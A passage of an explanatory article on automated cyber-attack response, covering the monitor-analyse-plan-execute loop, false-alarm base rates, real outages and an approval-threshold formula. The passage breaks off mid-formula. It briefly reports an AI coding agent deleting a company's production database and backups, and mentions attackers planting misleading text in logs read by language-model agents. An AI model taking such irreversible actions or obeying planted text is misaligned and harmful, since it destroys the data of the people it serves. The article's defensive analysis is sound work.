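# Automated response to cyber attacks: which actions run without approval, how people oversee them, and how plans are tested by simulation

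## What is a closed-loop response to a cyber attack?

A closed-loop response to a cyber attack is a cycle in which software observes a network, decides how to respond to an attack, acts on the network and uses the observed result to decide what to do next. Its response actions are changes that stop the attack or repair its damage, such as isolating a computer, disabling an account or blocking an address. Few organisations have handed the whole cycle to software. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026) describes incident response as still largely manual and cites an IBM report in which 60% of the surveyed organisations took more than 100 days to respond to and recover from incidents.

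The design comes from a more general idea about running computers. In 2001 IBM warned that computing systems were growing too complex for people to manage by hand. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), by IBM researchers Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess, proposed that systems should manage themselves according to their administrators' goals. Each server, database or larger service would have a manager program that monitors it, analyses the findings, plans a change and executes it, using shared knowledge at every step. This is usually called the MAPE-K loop, after the initials of the four steps and "knowledge". The proposal already included defence against attacks, which it called self-protection.

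Security researchers still build on the loop. Ali and Fransen (2025), in *Set of ACR development guidelines*, use it as the basic structure for systems that withstand attacks and recover from them without direct human control. Hussain, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Native Closed-Loop Security for 6G-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, call their steps sense, detect, mitigate and learn, and acknowledge that the structure is the same.

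### One attack, followed round the loop

The running example is an invented company that keeps its contracts and invoices on one file server. Each night, a program copies those files to a backup store using a service account, which is a login for programs rather than people. The order-processing program uses the same account to save invoices, which is poor practice. An attacker has stolen the account's password. At 02:14 on a Tuesday, the attacker uses an infected computer in the sales office to log in to the file server and starts encrypting about 2,000 files a minute, intending to demand payment for the decryption key.

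Monitoring condenses raw records. The identity system logs a login from an unfamiliar computer, the file server logs thousands of overwritten files, and the firewall logs heavy traffic between two machines that seldom exchange any. In IBM's (2004) version, this step collects such details and organises them into situations for analysis. Here the situation is that the backup account is overwriting files far faster than usual, from a computer it has never used. Many organisations do this work with a security information and event management (SIEM) platform, which gathers logs in one place and compares them with a baseline of normal activity. A SIEM platform covers only the machines connected to it. The Australian government's guidance, *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), gives the example of an organisation that collects data from 10 of its 12 directory servers and so has a blind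 spot at the other two.

In the analysis step, the software judges whether anything needs to change. The activity may be an attack, or an administrator may have switched on encryption for the backups yesterday and moved the job to a spare computer. In the second case the alert is a false positive, meaning that a detector has reported legitimate activity as an attack. A probability is therefore more useful than a verdict. In *System Component-Level Self-Adaptations for Security via Bayesian Games* (2021), the analyser estimates how likely particular components are to be under attack, which malicious actions might follow and what the attacker stands to gain. Suppose that the company's software estimates a 95% probability of an attack and identifies the account, the sales computer and the file server as its scope.

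The software then plans a response based on that judgement, the list of available actions and the company's objectives. It could disable the account, cut off the sales computer, shut down the server, or do nothing until somebody has looked. Suppose it chooses to disable the account and then isolate the computer. If the company wants a human in the loop, a person must approve these actions before they run. With a human on the loop, the actions run unless a person stops them, or they run and a person reviews them afterwards.

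Execution turns the plan into commands, and each command returns a result. *STAIR* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a command can complete without advancing the recovery. In the example, the identity system confirms at 02:16 that it has disabled the account, but the file server keeps losing files because the session that the attacker opened two minutes earlier is still live. Only another round of monitoring reveals this. A script that sent its one command and stopped would have reported success. The closed loop plans again and ends the open session.

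The steps of the loop draw on shared knowledge. *Embedded System Evolution in IoT System Development Based on MAPE-K Loop Mechanism* (2022) lists network topology, past logs and policies as part of this knowledge, and *A Domain Driven Design Based Reference Architecture for IoT Systems Engineering* (2026) adds models of the running system's architecture. For the invented company, the most important entry is that order processing depends on the backup account. Without that entry, the planner can't consider the effect on orders before disabling the account. Jiang and colleagues keep the state of the incident as a graph in which the points are machines, files and defenders, and the links are attack steps and responses. Their system updates the graph after every action because a language model that relies on a long, growing text record can lose early evidence.

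### Tools and response actions

Most changes go through three kinds of tool. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on individual computers, records what programs do, and can stop a program or cut the computer off from the network. Firewalls pass or block traffic between parts of the network. Identity systems hold the accounts and control who may log in. Orchestration software, usually sold as SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response), sends commands to these tools according to playbooks, which are written procedures for particular types of event.

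| Response action | Usual tool | Use in the example | What else it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a computer | EDR | Cuts off the sales computer | One salesperson's work |
| Stop a program | EDR | Ends the encryption program | Little, if it is the right program |
| Disable an account | Identity system | Prevents new logins with the stolen password | Backups and order processing |
| Replace a password | Identity system | Makes the stolen password useless | Both programs, until somebody gives them the new one |
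| Block traffic | Firewall | Separates the sales office from the file server | Access to files for the whole sales office |
| Shut down a server | Administration tools | Stops the encryption outright | Access to files for everyone |

Similar response actions can differ in how easily they can be reversed. MITRE's *Evict*, part of a catalogue of defensive techniques, distinguishes locking an account, which is temporary, from revoking credentials, which deletes them permanently. A locked account is easy to roll back, which means returning the system to its state before the response action. MITRE also lists control over remote file access. In the example, this could mean refusing the account's requests from the sales computer while the order program keeps running.

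Some commercial products already take such actions without approval. Microsoft's automatic attack disruption blocks all traffic to and from a suspicious device and suspends compromised accounts. The security team can undo every automatic action and exempt chosen accounts and devices, although Microsoft advises against exemptions. Microsoft describes one case that resembles the running example. It reports that about half an hour after the attack began, the attackers used a stolen account to try to encrypt other machines remotely from a device that did not run the protective software. The product had already contained that account, and it contained others when the attackers switched to them later that day. The case is the vendor's own description of a success, and the product protected only the machines enrolled in it.

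### Six stages

Stopping the encryption does not finish the job. Gao and colleagues, following a taxonomy from MITRE, divide a response into six stages, which would look like this at the invented company:

1. Containment stops the attack from spreading, before anyone removes the attacker or restores services. The software ends the session, disables the account and isolates the sales computer.
2. Assessment establishes scope and severity: which files the attacker encrypted, and whether other passwords are in the attacker's hands.
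3. Preservation secures evidence, such as a copy of the sales computer's memory.
4. Eviction removes the attacker's access. The malware goes, and the service account gets a new password.
5. Hardening prevents a repeat. The company patches the sales computer and finally gives its two programs separate accounts.
6. Restoration brings back services and user access, here by recovering the files from the last good backup and restarting order processing.

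Real incidents do not follow the list in order. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) points out that a single filter can achieve containment and eviction together when the attack is a flood of malicious traffic. New evidence can also reopen a stage that looked complete, as when a second stolen account sends the company back to containment. An action that helps one stage can hinder another. According to *Cybersecurity as a Service* (2024), powering off a machine may be the surest way to stop encryption, but it destroys evidence held in memory.

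Researchers have turned the stages into a mathematical planning problem. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) represents the state of the recovery at step *t* as six yes-or-no entries,

*s*ₜ = (contained, assessed, preserved, evicted, hardened, restored),

where an entry becomes 1 once its stage is complete. An action *a*ₜ has a cost *c*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), the minutes it takes in that state. Gao and colleagues look for the strategy that minimises the expected total, E[Σₜ *c*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)], on the way to a full row of ones. The defender never observes the true state, only alerts and logs that correlate with it, so the planner works with probabilities.

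The penalty for each action is the time it takes, which varies widely. Isolating a computer may take seconds, and forensic analysis several hours. For a network of several machines, Gao and colleagues add a second penalty for leaving important machines waiting. They count harm to legitimate work only indirectly, through the time until restoration. Disabling the backup account would therefore carry a small penalty because it takes a few seconds, regardless of what happens to the orders.

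### Automation and autonomy

Automation means carrying out a set rule, while autonomy means choosing among actions. Ali and Fransen use a NATO definition, in which an autonomous system understands a higher-level intent and chooses a course of action from several alternatives without depending on human oversight. Ko (2020), in *Cyber Autonomy*, uses the word for a partnership in which people supply the strategy and software supplies the speed and scale. The NATO sense is more useful here because it separates who chooses an action from who must approve it. A simple rule may disable accounts without anyone's approval and have no autonomy, while an agent that devises a whole plan may still need approval to carry it out. A system's autonomy level is how far it may go with a given type of action on a given class of asset before a person must decide.

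With a fixed rule, the software makes no choices. For example, it disables any account that overwrites more than 500 files in a minute. Playbooks are longer and have branches, so the software might check whether the account belongs to a person or a program and respond differently to each, but people write the branches and conditions in advance. Ko calls playbooks hardcoded heuristics and considers it premature for the industry to market such products as autonomous. Ali and Fransen argue that rules are enough in a stable environment with predictable inputs, where autonomy only adds complexity.

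A learned policy chooses its own response from a list of possible actions. Such policies usually come from reinforcement learning, in which a program repeatedly tries actions, typically in a simulated network, and adjusts its behaviour according to the numerical reward it receives for each outcome. The policy can take account of later consequences as well as the next step, which *Automated Cyber Defence* (Vyas, Hannay and colleagues, 2023) calls a sequential response. The lists have been short. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition network of 13 computers with 158 possible defensive actions, of which the winning entry considered 36. It also shows that realistic lists grow quickly, since ten computers, each with ten programs that have ten security settings apiece, already give 1,000 actions, compared with at most 361 legal moves in the board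 game Go.

Language-model agents have the widest choice of actions, since they can read logs, decide what to investigate next and write the commands themselves. Designers usually limit that choice. Jiang and colleagues confine their agent to 33 response capabilities. Gao and colleagues use a conventional planner to rank the machines by priority and a language model to write the commands for the top-ranked machine. The model was trained further on 68,000 past incidents and their responses. They test its commands on a replica of the network before using them. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) also tests commands on a replica first.

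These replicas vary in realism. A simulation is an abstract model of the network in which attacks and defences are state changes. The file server, for example, might be either "clean" or "compromised". A simulation runs fast but leaves out detail, such as the session that outlasted the account. An emulation runs real operating systems, services or device software, often on virtual machines, so defenders can try real commands on it and see what breaks. A digital twin is a replica of a real system, kept similar enough that tests on the replica inform decisions about the original. It can contain a simulation, an emulation or both. Gao and colleagues use simulation for planning and emulation for checking commands.

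### The cost of waiting and the cost of acting

The argument for letting the software act at once is that testing a plan and asking a person both take time. If the analyst on duty at the example company needs fifteen minutes to wake up, log in and understand the alert, the attacker encrypts another 30,000 files and may move on to a second server.

Now suppose the other explanation was true, and an administrator had moved the backup job to a spare computer. The software still disables the account at 02:16. The backup fails, and the order program can no longer save invoices. This is a misfire, a response action that harms legitimate activity because it was unwarranted, too broad or wrongly executed. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* warns that badly configured orchestration software may mistake regular behaviour for an incident, isolate it and disrupt services.

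The damage depends on the action's reach, or "blast radius" in industry terms, which is how many users, machines and services it can affect, directly or through dependencies. For some systems, even a correct diagnosis does not justify the obvious action. Ko's example is the software that runs a nuclear power plant, which nobody should shut down abruptly. The stakes are lower at the invented company, but at 02:16 the response software cannot tell from its evidence whether there is an attacker. It risks losing the company's files if it waits and causing a needless outage if it acts.

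## How do automated responses misfire in live networks?

Automated response software can go wrong at any stage from detection to action. It may report an attack where there is none, or detect a real attack and switch off far more than necessary. It may choose an otherwise sensible action without any record of what else relies on the affected machine. A faulty rule can repeat the same error on every computer that runs it. Two automated systems on the same network can keep reversing each other's changes. An attacker can also trigger a response deliberately.

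Operators have published detailed post-mortems of a few large outages, but these are an imperfect guide to the dangers of automated response. In some of them a person chose the action, and an update to defensive software caused the largest, with no attack or response involved. These cases still show how far one change can spread and what would have stopped it, but not how often software misjudges an attack.

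### The base rate of real attacks

Suppose a company's network produces 100,000 events a day, 10 of which belong to real attacks. The company's detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events. It therefore raises 9 true alarms a day and about 100 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real. False alarms outnumber true ones despite the low error rate because there are about 10,000 harmless events for every attack event.

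The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. If *p* is the share of events that belong to attacks, *d* the share of attacks that the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless events that it flags, then

P(attack | alarm) = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *p* at 0.0001, the false alarms in the denominator are about eleven times as large as the true ones. Catching more attacks hardly changes the result, while flagging fewer harmless events changes it a great deal:

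| Illustrative detector | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of attacks, flags 0.1% of harmless events | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Catches every attack, flags 0.1% of harmless events | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Catches 90% of attacks, flags 0.01% of harmless events | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| Two independent detectors must agree, each catching 90% and flagging 0.1% | 8.1 | 0.1 | 99% |

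The 99% figure assumes that the detectors are independent, and detectors on one network seldom are. In the running example, the administrator switched on encryption for the backups and moved the job to a spare computer. One detector looks for logins from unfamiliar computers and another for mass changes to files. The same legitimate change set off both, so their agreement adds much less evidence of an attack than the table suggests.

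The 95% that the response software estimated in that example is the probability of an attack given all the evidence, which is also different from a detector's catch rate. If such estimates are accurate, one in twenty actions taken at that level will be a misfire. The company can check the estimates only by investigating each action afterward.

Real alert queues look worse than the invented one. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) cites a four-year study of security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's alerts. Analysts there faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or roughly two to thirteen a day, related to true attacks. The rest included attempted attacks as well as harmless triggers, so not all were false positives in the strict sense. Responding automatically to every alert would still be absurd, and organisations that let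 software act without approval do so only for a chosen part of the queue.

AT&T Cybersecurity's *Stories from the SOC* describes a false positive in which a customer's endpoint product, SentinelOne, classed process automation software on one server as malware and automatically stopped it. The next morning the customer complained that the software was critical to the business and should never be stopped. It had run on that server for several months, with SentinelOne installed, before the product reacted to it, so a long quiet period is poor evidence that a detector will leave a program alone. AT&T uses the story to argue for having people choose the response, a service it sells, but the misclassification itself is an ordinary error.

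### A sound complaint and the wrong target

On 6 February 2025, an employee at Cloudflare, which runs network and storage services for other companies' websites, was handling a complaint about a phishing site hosted on R2, Cloudflare's file storage service. The employee mistakenly disabled the R2 Gateway, the component that checks and serves every request to R2, instead of the one site or its storage area (Cloudflare, 2025). All R2 operations failed for all customers for 59 minutes.

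The outage spread to services that keep their data on R2. Uploads and delivery failed completely in Cloudflare's video service, and three quarters of queries failed in Vectorize, a database product. Customers lost no files stored on R2, but some lost up to 13.6% of the data in jobs that were delivering logs to R2.

A person chose this action, but the controls that failed are ones that automated responses need too. Cloudflare's abuse-handling system had no check to prevent it from disabling the company's own production accounts, so it accepted the command as it would have accepted one against a customer's phishing page. Software with the same permissions and the same gap could have issued the same command, and faster. The case is also evidence against the idea that requiring a human decision limits an action's reach, since the human decision was the mistake here.

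Reversing an action can take up much of an outage, even after engineers have identified the cause. According to Cloudflare's timeline, the employee disabled the gateway at 08:12, and engineers identified the cause at 08:42. Four minutes later they tried to switch the gateway back on with an internal administration tool, but the tool itself relied on R2. They had to call an operations team with deeper system access, which began work at 08:57. The service recovered at 09:13, so the repair took slightly longer than the diagnosis.

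Afterwards, Cloudflare blocked such actions against internal accounts and began work on requiring a second person's approval for unusual actions. The block applies whether a person or an automated system requests the action, while a second person's approval helps only if that person notices that the target is wrong.

### Dependencies outside the plan

The administration tool depended on R2, and nobody knew this or at least nobody had taken it into account. At the invented company, the order program's use of the backup account would be another unknown dependency if the response software had no record of it. The software would then misfire even if its diagnosis were perfect.

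A justified security measure can still break legitimate software. In April 2026 Microsoft's Windows updates began blocking vulnerable versions of a driver, a piece of low-level software that several backup products use to open disk images. *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* (iTnews, 2026) reports that the driver's flaw had a severity rating of 9.3 out of 10, which was good reason to block it. But some backup programs could no longer open their images, and users risked timeouts when restoring from them. Backups are what an organisation needs most after an encryption attack. The block was preventive rather than a response to an attack in progress, and Microsoft may have foreseen the damage and judged the flaw to be worse. The same trade-off arises whenever response software blocks a shared component.

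Replacing a password or key has the same difficulty. It is a standard step after a theft, but it works only if every legitimate program receives the new credential before the old one stops working. Six weeks after the phishing incident, Cloudflare's engineers deployed new credentials for the R2 Gateway incorrectly. Jones (2025), in *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025*, reports that every attempt to write to R2 failed for 1 hour and 7 minutes, as did about 35% of attempts to read from it. This was another human action, and the decision to replace the credentials was itself sound.

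### One error on many machines

A faulty rule in a widely used product can harm thousands of networks in the same hour because the vendor sends it to all of them, whereas an analyst's mistake usually harms one.

Microsoft Defender, the security software built into Windows, includes "attack surface reduction" rules, which block behaviour that attackers often use. One rule stops macros, the small programs inside Office documents, from calling certain Windows functions. On 13 January 2023, a faulty update to Defender's detection patterns made this rule match ordinary shortcut files, and Defender deleted them. Users lost the icons they used to start Office and other programs from the desktop, the Start menu and the taskbar.

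AppRiver (2023), a reseller that reposted Microsoft's incident notices, says the incident began at 08:51 UTC and the corrected update came at 18:03, a little over nine hours later. The correction stopped further deletions but did not restore the deleted files, and Microsoft did not close the incident until 19 January. In *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions*, Woodgate (2023) offered administrators a script that recreated Start menu links for many, but not all, of the affected applications. Microsoft was still updating its recovery instructions on 23 January.

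The deletions were a fully automated response, because the software classified activity as an attack and changed the machine without approval. The error came from the update, and the automatic action turned it into damage. Only customers who had set the rule to block were affected. In audit mode, the rule only recorded what it would have blocked, so it deleted no shortcuts.

Microsoft promised better testing and deployment procedures, faster detection of similar faults, and changes to stop the rule from removing files it was never meant to cover. The last of these addresses the most basic missing safeguard, since a rule about macros in documents could delete shortcuts to unrelated programs. A narrower permission would have limited the damage even with the faulty pattern.

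Testing the rule in advance would not have helped customers much. According to Prinos and Brush, Microsoft recommends running each of these rules in audit mode for 30 days before letting it block. An organisation that did this in December 2022 would have finished its test before the January update changed what the rule matched, so it would not have seen the effect of the change.

Defender made a similar error in the spring of 2026, when it quarantined two DigiCert root certificates, which Windows uses to decide which websites and programs to trust. El Balad's *إنذار خاطئ من Microsoft Defender يسقط شهادات DigiCert الموثوقة من ويندوز* traces the fault to an update of 30 April. Attackers had signed malware with fraudulently obtained DigiCert certificates, and the detections Microsoft added for that malware were loose enough to match legitimate root certificates too. A later update restored the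 certificates automatically, as iTnews confirms, and the effect on users seems to have been limited. Restoring the deleted shortcuts had required a separate script, whereas quarantine keeps the removed item, which makes this kind of mistake much easier to undo.

The largest case was caused by an update to security software, not a response to an attack. CrowdStrike's endpoint protection product, Falcon, runs a "sensor" on each computer. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a content update, a file of patterns for the sensor to look for, to gather data on possible new attack techniques. Windows computers that received it crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Microsoft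 estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million devices, under 1% of all Windows machines, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports. The crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did not fix computers that were already crashing and restarting in a loop. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that the number of Windows sensors online was back to about 99% of its level before the update by the evening of 29 July, ten days later.

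The crash happened because the definition for one type of pattern listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. For months this did no harm, because every pattern of that type accepted anything in the 21st field and the sensor never read it. Then one of the new patterns required a specific value there. The sensor tried to read the missing value, went past the end of its data in memory and crashed Windows.

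Several checks could have caught the mismatch, but none did. All twelve automated test cases accepted anything in the 21st field. The program that validated new content was written on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. CrowdStrike says it trusted the new patterns partly because four earlier ones of the same type had worked in production. The sensor also did not check whether a value existed before reading it.

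Of the missing safeguards, a staged rollout, in which a vendor sends a change to a few machines first and watches them, would have done the most to limit how many machines were affected. CrowdStrike already did this for new versions of the sensor, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Pattern updates skipped those stages because the company had designed them to keep up with changing threats. Speed is also the argument for letting software respond without approval. But this update was meant to collect data about attacks that might exist, and delaying it by an hour on most machines would have done very little harm compared with the faulty update.

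CrowdStrike now releases updates on the faster route in stages and lets customers control when they receive them. The incident should not count towards the error rate of automated responses, since Falcon was not responding to a detected attack. Like the Defender cases, however, it shows how widely an error in defensive software can spread, because such software has deep permissions on many similar machines.

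### Two automated systems on one network

Suppose the invented company also runs a program that compares its accounts with an approved list every ten minutes and corrects any difference. The response software disables the backup account at 02:16. At 02:20 the other program finds that a required account is disabled and enables it. The attacker logs in again, the response software disables the account again, and the cycle repeats until a person notices. Both programs are doing what their owners wanted, and each log shows a series of successful commands.

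Detailed public accounts of such a contest are hard to find. There is better evidence for a less obvious problem, where one automated system makes it hard for another to determine what its own actions have achieved. This evidence comes from a 2026 test of language models alongside a commercial endpoint product. Prinos and Brush, who ran the test, both work for Horizon3.ai, which sells NodeZero, the automated attacker they used.

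The two researchers used a small imitation of a company network, with eight computers running Microsoft Defender XDR, the version of Defender for organisations. They left its automatic investigation and response at the default setting, full automation. A language model, either Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B, chose which of Defender's configurable rules to switch on. NodeZero then attacked the network, and the model received the results before choosing again. The models therefore strengthened the network between attacks rather than responding during them. The researchers ran 20 attacks over nine days.

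Defender's automatic layer did most of the blocking. Across the 16 attacks that followed a model's changes, it made 4,707 blocks, compared with 51 by rules that the models had switched on. These figures probably exaggerate the difference, because Defender reports a rule's action at most once an hour for each process but reports every block by the automatic layer. Almost all the containment also concerned one user account, the one through which NodeZero entered the network, so thousands of blocks may follow from very few decisions. The proportions also varied, and in one attack the rules made five of the seven blocks. Still, anyone who looked only at the total would have credited the models with blocks that Defender made by itself.

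In a closed loop, a model can mistake the effects of another defence for those of its own rules. In the first pair of trials, two types of block by Defender's automatic layer fell from a total of 991 in the initial attack to just over 300 in the final one with either model. In the second pair, the total rose from 111 to 387 with Claude and fell from 111 to 86 with Cisco's model. The models chose much the same rules in all four trials, and Prinos and Brush attribute the swings to the automatic layer. A model that credited its own rules for the fall, or blamed them for the rise, would act on a false conclusion in the next round.

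Defender's automatic containment changed even when nobody touched its settings. The number of blocks differed by a factor of 8.9 between two initial attacks, which took place two days apart on the same laboratory network, with the same configuration and before either model had acted. Alerts left over from earlier trials may be part of the explanation. They raised the computers' risk scores and made Defender quicker to intervene, and the initial counts were much lower once the researchers began to clear this history fully. But new types of containment action also appeared during the nine days, and NodeZero does not take exactly the same path each time. The difference is good evidence that Defender's behaviour is unstable from a tester's point of view, but it doesn't establish why.

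In early trials Defender contained accounts, isolated machines and stopped NodeZero's actions so thoroughly that several attacks in a row produced almost no data. The researchers could release the isolated machines with software, but they had to release the contained accounts by hand in Microsoft's web portal because Microsoft offered no programming interface for it. Defender could therefore contain an account on its own, and no other automated system could undo it. That prevents the endless contest over the backup account, but a mistaken containment lasts until a person releases the account.

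One rule that the models chose was prone to false positives. It protects LSASS, the Windows process that holds login secrets, and it fired 55 times, mostly because of Windows' own system processes rather than NodeZero. Prinos and Brush give two breakdowns that differ in detail, with the same service process accounting for 69% of the events in one and 89% in the other. Nobody worked in the laboratory, so it is unknown whether such blocks would have done any harm in an office.

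The study covers one product, one attacker and one small network. It did not observe the models and Defender reversing each other's changes. The rules were aimed at stolen credentials and remote commands, while the automatic layer dealt mainly with movement between machines, so the two had few chances to conflict. A model that could isolate computers during an attack would have more chances to conflict with the automatic layer.

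### Responses that an attacker provokes

Attackers can also cause false alarms on purpose, which the base-rate calculation doesn't account for. If a company's software reliably disables accounts after certain signs of theft, an attacker who wants accounts disabled but lacks the permissions to do it has a reason to produce those signs, because the software will then disable the accounts.

The diagnosis can be correct in such a case. An attacker might be able to stop the invented company from processing orders without encrypting any files, simply by letting the response software detect that the backup account was compromised. Better detection does not solve this problem, because the attack is real. A narrower response helps, such as refusing only the account's requests from the sales computer.

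An attacker may trigger automated responses to disrupt the network, to distract defenders from activity in another part of it, or to cause so many needless interruptions that staff turn automatic response off. An attacker can also influence some of the content in the logs and messages that language-model agents read, and misleading text may affect what the agents decide to do.

Attackers can also target the defending system. In a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Lohn and colleagues write that trustworthy autonomous defence requires agents that nobody can steal, leak or compromise. An attacker who obtained a leaked agent could study its reactions in advance. Lohn and colleagues also call for logs of each decision and the reasons for it. Without these logs, an operator reviewing a disabled account would find it hard to tell whether the system disabled it by accident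 or an attacker provoked the response.

It is unclear how often attackers succeed in this. Cloudflare, Microsoft and CrowdStrike all traced their outages to their own errors, so those cases can't be used to estimate the rate.

### AI response agents in 2026

No public post-mortem from 2026 appears to document an AI agent misfiring while responding to an attack on a live network. This is weak evidence that such agents are safe, because an agent that wrongly isolates one computer causes only a small outage, and few organisations publish accounts of those. It is also uncertain what counts as an AI misfire. Prinos and Brush count the automatic layers of today's endpoint products as autonomous AI components, and by that definition some ordinary false positives may already be AI misfires.

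Large outages in November 2026 led to speculation about AI. Microsoft 365 failed for users around the world on 12 and 13 November. Microsoft's preliminary finding was that a software defect in its network gateways caused the failure, and the company said that neither cyber activity nor AI agents were involved (IBTimes UK, *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?*, 2026). Joe Levy, the chief executive of the security company Sophos, said in an interview that some recent outages probably came from organisations hurrying to patch and harden their systems against AI-powered attacks (Alspach, *Sophos CEO On Why The Push To Prevent AI Attacks May Be*, 2026). His explanation is plausible, given what the blocked driver did to backups, but it is a vendor's opinion and does not match Microsoft's preliminary findings on the largest of these outages.

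The closest documented case involves an AI agent that PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, was using for development work rather than attack response. In 2026, the agent deleted the company's production database and its backups. ITPro's *Agent 009… the nine-second warning* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and that no attacker is thought to have been involved. The agent was trying to complete a task and had permission to delete both the data and the backups. A response agent that can wipe infected machines and manage their backups would need similar permissions.

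## Which actions may run without human approval?

PocketOS's agent could delete a production database because it had permission to do so. An organisation that uses response software has to decide beforehand which actions the software may take without approval. It can start by comparing the damage an attack does while the software waits for approval with the harm the software does if it acts when there is no attack.

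### The threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *D* the damage a real attack does while the software waits for approval, and *F* the harm the action does if there is no attack. Assume for now that the reviewer always decides correctly and that the action works.

If the software waits, the company loses *D* when the attack is real and nothing when it isn't, because the reviewer refuses the action. The expected cost of waiting is *pD*. If the software acts at once, the company loses *F* when there is no attack, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*)*F*. Acting at once is better when

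*pD* > (1 − *p*)*F*, that is, when *p* > *F* / (*F* + *D*).

The disruption caused by a correct action doesn't count against running it without approval, because the reviewer would have approved the same action a little later and the company would have suffered the same disruption.

In one hypothetical case, wrongly isolating an office laptop costs $200 in lost work and support time, while an attacker left on it does $5,000 of damage before anyone responds. In another, wrongly shutting down a payment server costs $200,000 in lost sales, while waiting for someone to respond to an attack costs $50,000.

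| | Isolate a laptop | Shut down a payment server |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong action, *F* | $200 | $200,000 |
| Damage while waiting, *D* | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Threshold, *F* / (*F* + *D*) | about 4% | 80% |
| Expected cost of acting when *p* is 60% | $80 | $80,000 |
| Expected cost of waiting when *p* is 60% | $3,000 | $30,000 |

With the same 60% estimate, the software should isolate the laptop at once but ask a person before shutting down the server. The attack on the server does ten times as much damage during the wait, but wrongly shutting down the server does a thousand times as much harm as wrongly isolating the laptop. At a given estimate, the decision depends only on the ratio of *F* to *D*, which is a hundred times higher for the server.

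The company may also have a cheaper option, such as having the software block the payment server's connection to one suspicious outside address. If this costs $2,000 when it is a mistake and prevents half the damage, or $25,000, the threshold is 2,000 / (2,000 + 25,000), or about 7%. The software can block the connection immediately and leave the shutdown to a person, who now has more time to decide.

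### When the estimates are wrong

Response software may report probabilities that are too high. If it reports a 90% probability of an attack on the payment server, but only 70% of such reports turn out to be attacks, acting has an expected cost of $60,000, compared with $35,000 for waiting. The same error would not change the decision in the laptop case, because both figures are far above the threshold. Good estimates therefore matter most for the expensive actions, for which a company has the fewest past cases to check.

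A low threshold can also lead to too many isolations. The detector in the earlier base-rate example raised about 109 alarms a day, of which 8% were real. If every alarm concerned a laptop, the software would isolate all 109 machines, since 8% is above the 4% threshold. This would avoid $45,000 of damage and cause $20,000 of needless disruption. But few companies would tolerate that much disruption, and each mistake would cost more than $200 once the support desk fell behind. Staff would soon want the software turned off.

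The damage during the wait is also uncertain, partly because the length of the wait varies. If the $50,000 at the payment server builds up evenly over 15 minutes, a reviewer who answers in three minutes reduces *D* to $10,000 and raises the threshold to 95%. At the same rate, an hour's wait at night increases *D* to $200,000 and lowers the threshold to 50%, so a company could reasonably let its software do more at night than during office hours. But real damage seldom builds up evenly. A thief may copy the important data in the first minute, after which neither a fast reviewer nor automatic action would prevent much of the loss.

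Faster attacks generally raise *D*, which strengthens the case for automatic action, but they don't change *F*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as writing in July 2026 that attack activities which once took weeks can now take minutes.

Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose that a reviewer approves the action in a share *a* of real attacks and in a share *b* of false alarms, and let *L* be the loss when the reviewer refuses to act against a real attack, less the disruption that the refusal avoids. Acting at once is then better when

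*p* > (1 − *b*)*F* / ((1 − *b*)*F* + *aD* + (1 − *a*)*L*).

With a perfect reviewer, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, and this reduces to the simple rule. If the payment server's reviewer approves 90% of justified shutdowns and 20% of unjustified ones, and *L* is $500,000, the threshold falls from 80% to about 63%, because waiting for approval is worth less when the reviewer makes mistakes.

A more serious weakness of the rule is that it considers one action at a time. Suppose the software isolates 1,000 laptops, each with a correctly estimated 95% chance that isolation is right. If the errors are independent, about 50 isolations will be wrong, and very rarely more than 75. But if all 1,000 alarms come from one detection rule, and there is a 5% chance that that detection rule is faulty, the isolations are either all right or all wrong. The average is still 50 wrong isolations per episode, but about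 one episode in twenty stops work across the whole company, which does far more than 1,000 times the harm of wrongly isolating one laptop.

The faulty Defender and CrowdStrike updates caused errors of this kind. More accurate probabilities for individual laptops offer little protection, because a faulty rule may produce high confidence on every machine. As well as the threshold, companies therefore need limits that apply at any confidence level, such as a maximum number of isolations per hour or a list of servers the software may never act on.

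### Turning the rule into a policy

Few organisations calculate the rule's quantities for every action during an attack. Instead, they rate a few factors in advance and use the ratings as substitutes. They use the strength of the evidence for *p*. The speed of the attack and the time it takes to reach a reviewer determine *D*.

The cost of a wrong action depends on its reach, the importance of the assets and how easily someone can reverse it. A rough formula is

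*F* = *ht* + *K*,

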